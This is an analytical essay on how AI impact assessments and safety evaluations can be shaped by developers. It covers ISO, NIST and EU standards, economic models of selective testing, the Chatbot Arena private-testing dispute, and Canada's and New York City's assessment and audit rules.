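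The objection to discretion is that it lets the organisation under assessment define what an adequate assessment is. Edelman and Talesh call this danger legal endogeneity. Metcalf and colleagues trace it to ambiguity in the law. Laws need some ambiguity because legislators can't describe every system in advance and businesses want room for managers to use their judgment. Companies then fill the gap with their own terms for compliance.

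Suppose a law requires employers to "assess the risks of unfair treatment". The supermarket chain's lawyers decide that comparing men and women is enough, and a consultant turns their report into a template and sells it to other chains. Five years later, a regulator judges whether another employer's assessment was good enough by looking at what employers normally do. By then, even if everyone has acted in good faith, the template may have become the working meaning of the law without legislators voting for it or carers having a chance to object.

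Metcalf and colleagues present this as a risk for AI assessments, but they don't document a case of a regulator accepting such a template. They also think self-study is better than no study. Still, the risk is plausible, because companies that act as their own forum have nobody to tell them the definition is too narrow. In the worst case they foresee, the assessment is reduced to a checkbox that records only whether the company did one.

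The arguments for discretion support letting the developer propose a method. They give much less support for letting it judge whether the method was adequate, which takes no special knowledge of the code. Metcalf and colleagues want the organisation and its forum to explain and justify to each other how they built their accounts of the system. Skoric and colleagues suggest that a template for the process could limit developers' freedom to put their own interests first. Together these ideas point to a workable division in which the developer still chooses its measures but has to explain why it compared the tool with human recruiters and left out carers, to a body that can reject the explanation. That body would need its own technical staff, which many regulators lack.

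### What three sets of standards fix and leave open

Published standards seem to offer a way to limit developers' control over assessments, since they let someone else define what a good assessment contains. They vary in how much they specify.

ISO/IEC 42005 is the standard most directly about impact assessment. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations whose members are national bodies, published it in May 2025 as *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*. It gives common definitions, a list of what to document (including the system's purpose, data, likely effects and foreseeable misuse), a classification of harms and benefits, and an example template. It would help with the hiring tool, because an assessor who worked through the headings would at least have to consider whom the tool affects and how it might fail.

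But the standard offers guidance and leaves the key decisions to the organisation. In ISO/IEC's final draft, from January 2025, the organisation defines the scope and boundaries of its assessment and decides when to do one. It may assess the whole system or a single component. If it decides to assess only "high-risk" systems, it should write down what it means by high-risk. Its "risk appetite", the amount of risk it is willing to accept, may also shape the process. Two companies could therefore follow the guidance conscientiously and assess quite different things. The draft also recommends making documents about the process available to interested parties "where appropriate", which the organisation judges for itself.

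The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published the AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 after circulating public drafts. The framework divides risk management into four functions. "Govern" covers policies and responsibilities, "map" describes the system's context and the people it may affect, "measure" covers choosing and using tests, and "manage" covers responding to the results. The framework is voluntary, and NIST deliberately lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. Political pressure can also influence which harms the framework includes. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST revise it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

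The European standards will carry more legal weight. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal, a system that conforms to it gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities presume it meets the matching requirements of the AI Act. Developers may prove compliance in another way, but following the standard is safer, so the people who write it will strongly influence what compliance means in practice.

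Even so, the draft on risk management "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It explains how to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risk and judge what remains, and it requires developers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk. The developer of the hiring tool would have to choose a ratio at which it would withhold the product and defend that choice with evidence, but it could still choose 0.70. A draft on bias, which DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates to November, gives developers similar discretion. Its scope includes bias that the developer and deployer do not want "according to their specification" of the system. If neither specification mentions carers, a developer could argue that the system has no unwanted bias against them to treat.

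| | ISO/IEC 42005 | NIST framework | European standards for the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it fixes | Definitions, headings to document, an example template | Four functions and the outcomes that belong to each | Required steps for developers, such as setting and recording criteria for acceptable risk |
| What it leaves open | Scope, timing, the meaning of "high-risk" | Measures and tolerance for risk | Acceptable levels of risk, in the current draft |
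| Who drafts it | Experts from national standards bodies | A US government agency, with public comment | Experts in a joint committee of two private standards organisations |
| Legal effect | None by itself | None by itself | Presumption of conformity, after the Commission approves and cites the standard |

None of the three would have told the two employers whether to pool their results.

Public bodies and other deployers in Europe face a further gap, because the Commission's request for standards covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act but not the fundamental rights assessments in Article 27. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities, shows that the European committee was working on a technical report about these assessments in July. A technical report can guide a city council, but it doesn't give the council a presumption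 that its assessment is good enough. Frontier developers have no harmonised standard either. European Parliament Research says that as of October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested one for general-purpose models and was pointing developers to its code of practice.

### Who writes the European standards

Because of that presumption, it matters who sits on the drafting committee. The two European organisations responsible, CEN and CENELEC, set up the committee, JTC 21, in 2021. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity that works by consensus. Seven Commission officials follow the committee as non-voting observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts but don't write them.

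The Ombudsman was looking into a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying. The group alleged that a few large companies dominated the work, and argued that rules with legal effect should come from a process open to public scrutiny. It had asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission answered that it held no documents showing them. The Commission, which is responsible for approving the standards, therefore could not use its own records to confirm or refute the allegation.

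In its defence, the Commission says it controls the result. A dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, and the Commission will check each finished standard against the Act before citing it. The European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. These checks protect against a standard that contradicts the law, but they are weaker against one that leaves a decision to developers, because the Commission says it is not allowed to interfere with technical content that satisfies the legal requirements.

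The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration, but two days later she called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

Delays in drafting standards have reduced the opportunity to object. Members and stakeholders comment on a draft during a stage called the enquiry, and a formal vote normally follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that the vote can now be skipped if the enquiry goes well, and that comments from the enquiry will then go into the next version of the standard. A trade union could point out during the enquiry that a draft ignores carers, and the first edition could still be published unchanged. The standards bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary. They also planned to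 have a smaller group finish the most delayed drafts. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the changes could undermine consensus.

Trade unions and campaign groups can take part, but they often struggle to find the time and money for years of technical meetings. The Commission saw a draft of the risk management standard before the public enquiry. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), the committee completed the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, with a revised scope still awaiting approval.

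### What deployers need from developers

A deployer can adopt an excellent standard and still be unable to complete the assessment, because the developer has much of the information. In the pooled example, employer 1 can calculate its own ratio of 0.70 if it records which group its applicants belong to. It can't easily find out why the ratio is so low. The cause might be the model, the cut-off or a difference between the applicants, and to separate these the employer would need to know at least the following:

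- what the score predicts, such as a manager's rating or how long a person stays in the job
- which parts of a CV affect the score
- whose records the developer used for training, and how old they are
- how often the model is wrong about people in each group
- what changed in the latest update, and whether other customers have reported problems.

An employer can learn some of this by testing. It could submit pairs of CVs that are identical except for a three-year gap and compare the scores. That would show whether the gap matters for those CVs, but not what data the developer trained the model on or how the model performs elsewhere. Metcalf and colleagues cite Selbst's warning that public agencies may use software without understanding what it does, which in policing can lead to discriminatory effects.

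The developer lacks information too. It may not know that the chain uses a cut-off of 70, that recruiters ignore the tool's explanations, or that half the applicants in one town share a surname the software misreads. So neither company's assessment can replace the other's. If a developer reports that its tool is fair "across our customers", employer 1 learns almost nothing about whether the tool is fair to its own applicants.

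Developers already have formats for passing on what they know. Google researchers proposed model cards, short records of how a team developed a model, which accompany the model so that another team doesn't unknowingly use it for something risky. Datasheets, another format that Metcalf and colleagues describe, document data in a similar way. The developer determines how informative either document is. A model card that gives a single error rate for all applicants would be accurate but of little use to someone looking for unequal treatment.

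The AI Act makes part of this exchange compulsory for high-risk systems. Under Article 13, developers must give deployers instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Deployers must take this information into account in their Article 27 assessments. It isn't yet clear how much detail a city council will be able to demand, because "where appropriate" is open to interpretation and the European standard on transparency was still in development in July 2026.

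The problem grows when the supply chain includes more companies. If the software company built its hiring tool on a frontier developer's model, it may not know what that model's training data contained, and so couldn't tell the supermarket chain. The supermarket chain then depends on a developer with which it has no contract. It has the best chance of getting answers before it signs with the software company, when it can still refuse to buy. It could make the purchase conditional on receiving group-level error rates, notice of every update and permission to test the tool on its own job applications.

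## How choosing the test and the stopping point changes the result

Even if a developer and a regulator agree on what to measure and how good a result must be, the developer can influence the outcome by deciding which test to run, how often to run it and when to stop. Economists' simple models of these choices leave out most of what happens in a real assessment, but they show how much a developer gains from controlling the testing and when outsiders can correct for it.

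### A test designed to persuade

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that a person can often change a rational decision-maker's choice by choosing what evidence she sees, even if she knows his motive. In the paper's example, a prosecutor who always wants a conviction chooses the investigation, and a judge wants to convict only the guilty. The same reasoning applies to a developer who always wants approval and a regulator who wants to approve only safe systems.

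Suppose 30 of every 100 systems are safe, and nobody knows which, including the developer. The regulator approves a system if the chance that it is safe is at least 50%. Without any test it approves nothing, because 30% is too low. With a perfect test, which every safe system passes and every unsafe one fails, it approves 30. The developer can do better with a less accurate test:

1. Every safe system should pass, because failing one would lose an approval and make a pass less convincing. That gives 30 passes.
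2. Let *u* be the number of unsafe systems that also pass. The chance that a passing system is safe is then 30 ÷ (30 + *u*).
3. The regulator needs this to be at least 0.5, so *u* can be at most 30.
4. There are 70 unsafe systems, so the test can let through 30 of 70, or three in seven.

The regulator now approves 60 of the 100 systems, and half of those are unsafe. Its reasoning is correct, since a system that passes has a 50% chance of being safe. But the test doesn't make the regulator right more often. If it had rejected everything, it would have been right about 70 systems. With the developer's test, it is right about the 40 it rejects and 30 of the 60 it approves, which is also 70.

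Such a test need not look suspicious. A chatbot's developer might try only well-known tricks for getting around the model's restrictions and report the results accurately, though these tricks might catch only four in seven unsafe systems.

More generally, if a share *p* of systems is safe and the regulator's threshold is *t*, the developer can get a share *p* ÷ *t* approved. Raising the threshold to 90% cuts approvals from 60 to about 33, of which only three are unsafe. If 60% of systems were safe and the threshold were still 50%, the developer would do best to run no informative test, because the regulator would already approve everything. This gives a regulator that starts out optimistic a particular reason to make testing compulsory.

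The model assumes that both sides start with the same estimate of 30%, that the regulator understands exactly how the test works, and that the developer must report the result whatever it is. Few developers could tune a test to pass exactly three in seven unsafe systems, so 60 approvals is an upper limit. But many developers can withhold a bad result, which the model rules out.

### Running a test until it passes

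Suppose the regulator chooses the test instead, and chooses a good one. Every safe system passes, and an unsafe system has only a 5% chance of passing by luck. But the developer runs the test as often as it likes and reports only a pass. The chance that an unsafe system fails all ten of ten independent runs is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. With 20 runs the chance is 64%, and with 50 it is 92%.

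Suppose 30 of 100 systems are safe. If each system takes the test once, three or four of the 70 unsafe systems pass, and a system that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. If developers can make ten hidden attempts per system, 28 unsafe systems pass at least once, and that chance falls to 52%. With eleven attempts, it falls just below 50%. A regulator that knew about the attempts would then refuse approval, but one that believed each system had been tested only once would keep approving them.

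The calculation holds only if the runs are independent. An unchanged model may give nearly the same answers to the same questions each time, so a developer may gain little by only repeating the test. It can gain more by drawing new questions, rewording the instructions or changing how it scores the answers. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of models running inside additional software, found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety effect. One of its checks covered 384 combinations of nine such choices.

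A developer can also submit many different models. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that developers who know how often bad models pass have a reason to submit them whenever the expected reward exceeds the cost. If a submission costs $1 million and a bad model passes 5% of the time, submitting one is profitable on average when approval is worth more than $20 million.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

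The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns a popularity ranking rather than a safety test. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that accounts for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

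The researchers found that some companies had tested several versions of a model privately and could withdraw the ones they didn't want to publish. In a sample of contests from January to March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten from Google. They found one from the start-up Reka and none from academic laboratories. They identified the anonymous models by asking each one which company had made it, a method that TechCrunch noted is not foolproof.

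Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one of their own models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed its submissions.

The leaderboard's operators, who now call it Arena, replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was statistical noise. They are right about the noise, but their reply doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from it. The operators also denied favouring large companies. They said a policy published in March 2024 let any provider test as many versions as the site had capacity for.

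The size of the advantage is harder to settle. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from twenty in another. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the operators objected that the researchers had chosen the width of the bell curve from which the simulation drew scores, and that this choice determined the size of the gain. They also said that the simulation mixed lucky scores with real differences between versions, and that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. They estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

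A rough calculation puts the gain from luck between these figures. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points either way, which suggests a standard error of about 10 points. The highest score among 27 identical models would then be about 20 points too high on average, and more votes would reduce that gain. Luck alone therefore probably added much less than 100 points, though a 17-point difference was enough to pass four competitors.

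Meta's case involved more than luck. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the operators said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the team had slightly "fudged" its results and had not run the same model on every benchmark. More votes would not solve this problem, since they would only make the customised version's score more precise.

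Singh and colleagues wanted the operators to publish every score, ban withdrawals and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. The operators mostly chose other remedies. Under its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025), from May, if more than ten models had been tested privately in parallel, LMArena labelled the released model's score "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 fresh votes. In September, LMArena replaced this with a "preliminary" label for any model that had been tested anonymously, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Under the rules that Arena (2026) updated in April, a company that wants a score for a model just before its public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. But companies may still test several private versions, receive the results confidentially and withdraw models.

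Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck. In the safety example, an unsafe system that passed one of ten hidden runs would have a 5% chance of passing a new one, so only about 2% of unsafe systems would get through both stages. However, fresh votes provide no information about the versions that the company discarded. That may not matter much for a ranking of chatbots, but a regulator would want to know if a company had to discard 26 dangerous versions to find one that passed a safety test.

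### Who decides when to stop

Developers often look at results as they arrive and decide whether to continue. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models this with an informer, who pays for the research and always wants approval, and an evaluator, who gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result. The informer stops when the evidence is just good enough for approval, or when it is so bad that further research isn't worth the cost.

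Suppose a developer starts with a 30% chance that its system is safe. The regulator approves at 50%, and the developer gives up at 10%. Honest evidence doesn't move a rational estimate up or down on average, so half of such systems must end at 50% and the other half at 10%. Of 100 systems, the regulator approves 50, of which 25 are unsafe, and developers abandon five that are safe. If testing cost nothing and took no time, the developer would give up only when the estimate was close to zero, and approvals would rise to about 60. Henry and Ottaviani prove that the outcome approaches Kamenica and Gentzkow's as costs and delays disappear. A developer can therefore get this result with an unbiased test if it controls when testing stops.

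They compare three ways of dividing control, each of which roughly matches a period in US drug regulation.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can do | US drug regulation | Resulting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informer authority | Accept or refuse a single application | Early twentieth century | Most bad products approved, fewest good ones abandoned |
| No commitment | Keep asking for more evidence | After a 1938 law | Fewest bad products approved, most good ones abandoned |
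| Evaluator commitment | Fix the approval standard before research starts | After a 1962 law | Between the other two |

A regulator bound by a fixed standard approves more bad products than one that can keep asking for more tests. This is because a regulator that doesn't pay for tests always wants more of them. The developer expects this and gives up early when results are weak, even on some good products. If the regulator promises to approve at, say, 70%, and keeps its promise when it would prefer to wait for 80%, the developer has a reason to continue. Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides do at least as well with the promise as without it.

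When research is free and immediate, a regulator that sets the standard in advance gets full information and makes no mistakes. But when research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, total welfare is higher if developers decide when they have tested enough. This is a serious argument for giving them that authority, since a demanding regulator can prevent useful products from reaching anyone.

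The argument for informer authority depends on whose welfare counts. Henry and Ottaviani add the informer's gains to the evaluator's and assume that approval is irreversible. When the supermarket chain buys the hiring tool, the chain is the evaluator, so the sum leaves out a carer whom the tool wrongly rejects. The argument is also weaker for many automated tests of AI models, which cost little to repeat because they don't have to recruit patients as drug trials do, unless delay would cause large losses.

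### Why silence should count as bad news

If developers may keep results private, perhaps outsiders can assume the worst about any developer that publishes nothing. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this argument in 1981. Suppose every developer knows its product's safety score, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing a provable score costs nothing. If buyers assumed that silent developers had an average score of 50, every developer above 50 would publish. The average among the rest would then be 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This continues until only the lowest-scoring developers have a reason to stay silent, and buyers can treat silence as a score of zero.

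The argument fails when buyers don't know whether a developer has a score to publish, because developers with bad results can hide among those that never ran the test. Suppose 30 of 100 systems are safe and a test identifies them perfectly. If half the developers run it, 15 systems pass and their scores are published. Of the 85 systems without a published score, 35 failed and 50 were never tested, and 15 of those 50 are safe. A system without a published score therefore has an 18% chance of being safe, which is lower than 30% but well above zero. If only one developer in ten runs the test, the chance is 28%, and a buyer learns almost nothing from a developer's silence.

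Henry and Ottaviani set a similar condition for their model. They say their results would still hold if the informer saw the evidence privately and could prove what it chose to disclose, but only if the evaluator could see how long the research had lasted. Outsiders rarely know how long AI testing lasted, and they seldom have a second source for the results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the public record and found that 98.2% had results reported by only one party. When a developer's report leaves out a well-known safety test, a reader usually can't tell whether the developer skipped the test or withheld a result it disliked.

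### Registration, full reporting and random timing

Scientists in other fields have dealt with selective reporting by registering their plans before they see the data. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls this practice "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation, although *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for it. Registration, full reporting and random timing each help with a different part of the problem.

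| Source of influence | Register tests in advance | Report every run | Choose the time at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lenient test | Little help, because the developer can register a lenient test | No help, since the model already assumes honest reporting | No help, because the test is just as lenient on any date |
| Repeated attempts | Fixes the number of attempts | Shows one pass beside nine failures | Helps only if the developer can't substitute another run |
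| Control over stopping | Can fix the stopping rule | Shows how long testing lasted, but doesn't stop the developer from ending it | Helps if an outsider also decides when testing ends |
| Silence | Tells outsiders which results to expect | Leaves nothing to infer | Little help unless outsiders know about the check |

None of the three remedies rules out a lenient test, so someone other than the developer must be able to reject the test or add another. A regulator could do this at registration by reviewing the plan before any results exist.

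Registration also fails if the developer has already seen the results. A drug company would struggle to hide a trial with hundreds of patients, but an AI developer can run a test privately in an afternoon and register it once it knows the model will pass. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how outside researchers can avoid this problem. Its researchers tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models, registered the full protocol on 25 March 2026, and committed to running a confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards, which was Grok 4.20. They could not adjust their method to suit that model's results because it was not yet available. A developer has its own model before anyone else does, so it would need a different safeguard, such as an outside body that keeps the test questions secret until the developer has submitted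 a final version.

Requiring developers to register every test would be impractical because engineers run thousands of small tests while building a model. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) suggests a more manageable approach for academic work, in which reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tried and treat unregistered findings as exploratory. A regulator could similarly let developers experiment freely, ask for a count of the attempts, and base its decision on one registered test of the final version.

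The evidence for random timing comes from Chilean fish markets. Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake each September, when the fish reproduces. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the government, that varied how often and how predictably inspectors visited markets. Researchers posing as shoppers measured the results. Many vendors kept selling hake but hid it, or put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August. Predictable visits had little effect. Unpredictable and less frequent visits reduced sales substantially, while more frequent visits backfired because vendors learned the inspectors' routine faster.

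A supermarket chain could adapt in a similar way to the fish sellers. If a regulator always examined the hiring records for March, managers could tell recruiters to overrule the tool that month and interview more women. The regulator could make this much harder by choosing the weeks at random after the chain had recorded its decisions. Frequent checks can shorten a harm that nobody is hiding, but the Chilean result suggests that they may also teach a company that wants to hide one what the inspectors look for.

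## What the Canadian and New York City rules produced

Canada and New York City have required assessments of automated decisions for long enough that outsiders can study the results. Canada introduced its rules for federal agencies in 2019, and New York City has required employers to obtain audits of certain hiring tools since July 2023. Both set a deadline and a method and require publication, but they largely let the organisation using a system judge whether the rules apply.

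### How Canada scores a system

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies when a federal agency uses software to make all or part of an administrative decision, so an agency can't avoid it just by leaving the last step to an officer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing a benefit application, deciding whether someone may enter the country and opening an investigation into a person's conduct.

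The agency must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. *Text changes to the Directive* (2024), a consultation paper from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, makes the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme responsible for the assessment, unless the head of the department names another senior official. The official responsible for the assessment may therefore also be the one who wants the system.

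Most of the questions are closed. They ask, for example, whether the system affects access to services or uses sensitive personal information, and whether a person can override it. Each answer adds points for risk or mitigation. A system with up to 25% of the possible risk points is at level I, one with up to 50% is at level II, one with up to 75% is at level III, and anything higher is at level IV. An agency that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points has 15% deducted from its risk score.

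If a benefits agency's answers earn 55% of the risk points, its software is at level III. With enough mitigation points, the score drops to about 47% and the software to level II. Agencies get many of those points for having procedures, such as a documented process for testing data for bias, so an agency can lower its level by having the process, whatever the tests find.

The level determines what else the agency has to do. The table gives some of the main requirements as they stood in 2024, before a review was finished. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* scheduled the review for publication in late spring 2025.

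| Level | Expected effects | Peer review | Who may make the final decision | Special approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | None | The system | None |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | At least one qualified reviewer | The system | None |
| III | High, hard to reverse | At least one qualified reviewer | A person | The department's top official |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | At least two qualified reviewers | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

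With the deduction, the benefits agency in the example could let the system make the final decision and would not need its top official's approval. Below level IV, nobody outside the department has to approve the system.

Canada is stricter about publication. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires an agency to release the final results of its impact assessment before the system goes into production. The agency must also review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

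### What the federal register reveals

In November 2025 the Canadian government published its first register of AI systems in federal use. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 departments and agencies. They counted features such as intended users, developers and data sources, then coded the descriptions by hand for what they revealed about the algorithm, the bureaucracy around it and the judgment left to staff. Their findings are about what a reader can learn from the register, because they did not examine the systems themselves.

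The register's entries usually show what a system is for and who built it. About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and many entries list faster work or smaller backlogs as expected benefits. But about a quarter of entries do not specify the data used, and few explain how staff learn to interpret the output or recognise a mistake. For example, the border agency's Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry gives almost no information about what officers do with a flag.

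Few completed impact assessments appeared in the register. The Starling Centre at Western University found published government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools, or about a dozen.

These figures can't establish widespread non-compliance. In the register, 44% of the systems were still in development, and an agency doesn't have to publish an assessment until just before production. Many others are chatbots, translators and search tools that may play no part in decisions about people. An outsider can't calculate a compliance rate from the register because it doesn't show how many systems the Directive covers.

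Some tools may not appear in the register. Since 2018 the immigration department has used Chinook, a tool that condenses visa files so officers can process them faster. Immigration lawyers complained that refusals had become generic and seemed unconnected to the evidence applicants had sent. The department maintains that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. Das and colleagues found no system of that name in the register, though they acknowledge that it could be listed under another name.

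### What visa applicants could learn

The immigration department did publish an assessment of another tool, which sorts overseas applications for temporary visas by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the assessment, and a peer review by Canada's National Research Council, with what applicants wrote on Reddit.

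The official documents contain some reassuring facts. The tool can't refuse anyone. When it finds an applicant eligible, an officer still checks for other problems, such as security risks, and makes the final decision. Its model is a decision tree, which sorts cases using simple tests that a person can follow. The assessment put the tool at level II.

The documents give little detail on which facts about an applicant count, or what separates a simple case from a complex one. Only nine of the 65 questions about risk asked for a long answer. The department reported that it had processes for bias testing, audit trails and change logs, but repeatedly noted that the materials were not public. It rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the tool automates only favourable findings.

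To study applicants' experiences, the researchers collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums in September 2025. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the posts in the three topics specifically about temporary visas, which made up about 5% of the total. One person described a friend who needed a visa for a four-hour layover, reported having C$1,500 for the stay and received a refusal that cited insufficient assets. "Is this not enough?" the person asked. Others compared waiting times or asked whether holding a US visa would speed things up. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November and wondered whether to reapply now or wait a year.

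The study shows that the assessment covered different questions from the ones applicants were asking. The department explained how it supervised its model, while applicants wanted to know how much money was enough and how long they would wait. Sorting applications can affect how quickly each one moves, and a rating that relies on the absence of automatic refusals doesn't account for that. The study doesn't show that the tool treated anyone unfairly, because officers, not the tool, made the refusals, and about 160 posts by people who chose to write on Reddit can't stand in for a survey of applicants.

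### Who decides that New York's law applies

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) prohibits employers from screening candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless the tool has had an independent audit within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The law covers private employers, so it could apply to the supermarket chain if the chain hires in the city.

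The city's 2023 rules define such tools narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor in the employer's decision, count for more than any other factor, or overrule a conclusion that the employer reached in another way. The chain chooses whom to interview by the score alone, so the law would cover the tool. If the chain instead gave equal weight to the score and a recruiter's rating, the score would no longer count for more than the other factor. The chain could then probably stop commissioning audits, even though it would still use the tool to score the same people.

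The employer makes this judgment itself. It doesn't have to file its reasoning with the city, and applicants can't see the weights.

### What the yearly audit contains

For a tool that selects people, the auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Black women. For a tool that scores people, the auditor finds the median score and compares the share of each group that scored above it.

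Using the median can hide much of the effect of a high cut-off. In the earlier example, men's scores averaged three points more than women's, and the ratio at the chain's cut-off was 0.61. If equal numbers of men and women apply, about 56% of the men and 44% of the women score above the median, so the audit would report a ratio of 0.79.

The employer is responsible for obtaining the audit, although in the city's example the employer asks the vendor, which sends the auditor data from several employers. The auditor must not have helped build, use or distribute the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. An employer may rely on pooled data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. If there isn't enough real data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data.

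The employer must then post the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. It must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them, but the rules do not require it to offer another way to apply.

Under New York City's Local Law 144, no audit result counts as a failure. In one of the city's illustrations, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 25% of Asian women score above the median compared with 75% of Hispanic men, a ratio of 0.33. The example has 12 Asian women and 16 Hispanic men, but even if the groups were larger, the law would let the employer post that ratio and keep using the tool. The employer could still face a claim under other discrimination laws, and the posted ratio might be useful evidence.

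### What employers posted

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might. The students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell University graduates, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

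The published results were mostly favourable. Of 386 impact ratios, only nine were below 0.8, the usual threshold for concern. One employer had taken its report down before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't reply to the researchers, so nobody outside knows whether it was hiding the figures or had stopped using the tool.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) drew on a much longer search, which found 116 audits in 44 reports posted between July 2023 and November 2024. Of these audits, 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios and is counted if even one is below 0.8.

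Their more serious finding was that the race or sex of some applicants was unknown in 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.90, and also assesses 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and none was selected, the women's rate would fall to 30% (45 of 150) and the ratio to 0.60. Using this assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones demographically.

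Some audits barely tested the tool. One auditor used a random number generator to produce scores for invented applicants, and another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. Employers also erased earlier results by posting new audits at the same web address. The researchers found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. An employer that has stopped using a tool doesn't need a new audit, so the other 12 may not all be violations.

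### The Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

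The department relied mainly on complaints, but people had trouble making them. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which carries out Local Law 144 audits. Job seekers also often can't tell that an employer is using a tool the law covers, so the very small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

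The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. But all 32 were included because they had already published audits, so the review couldn't find employers that should have published one and didn't.

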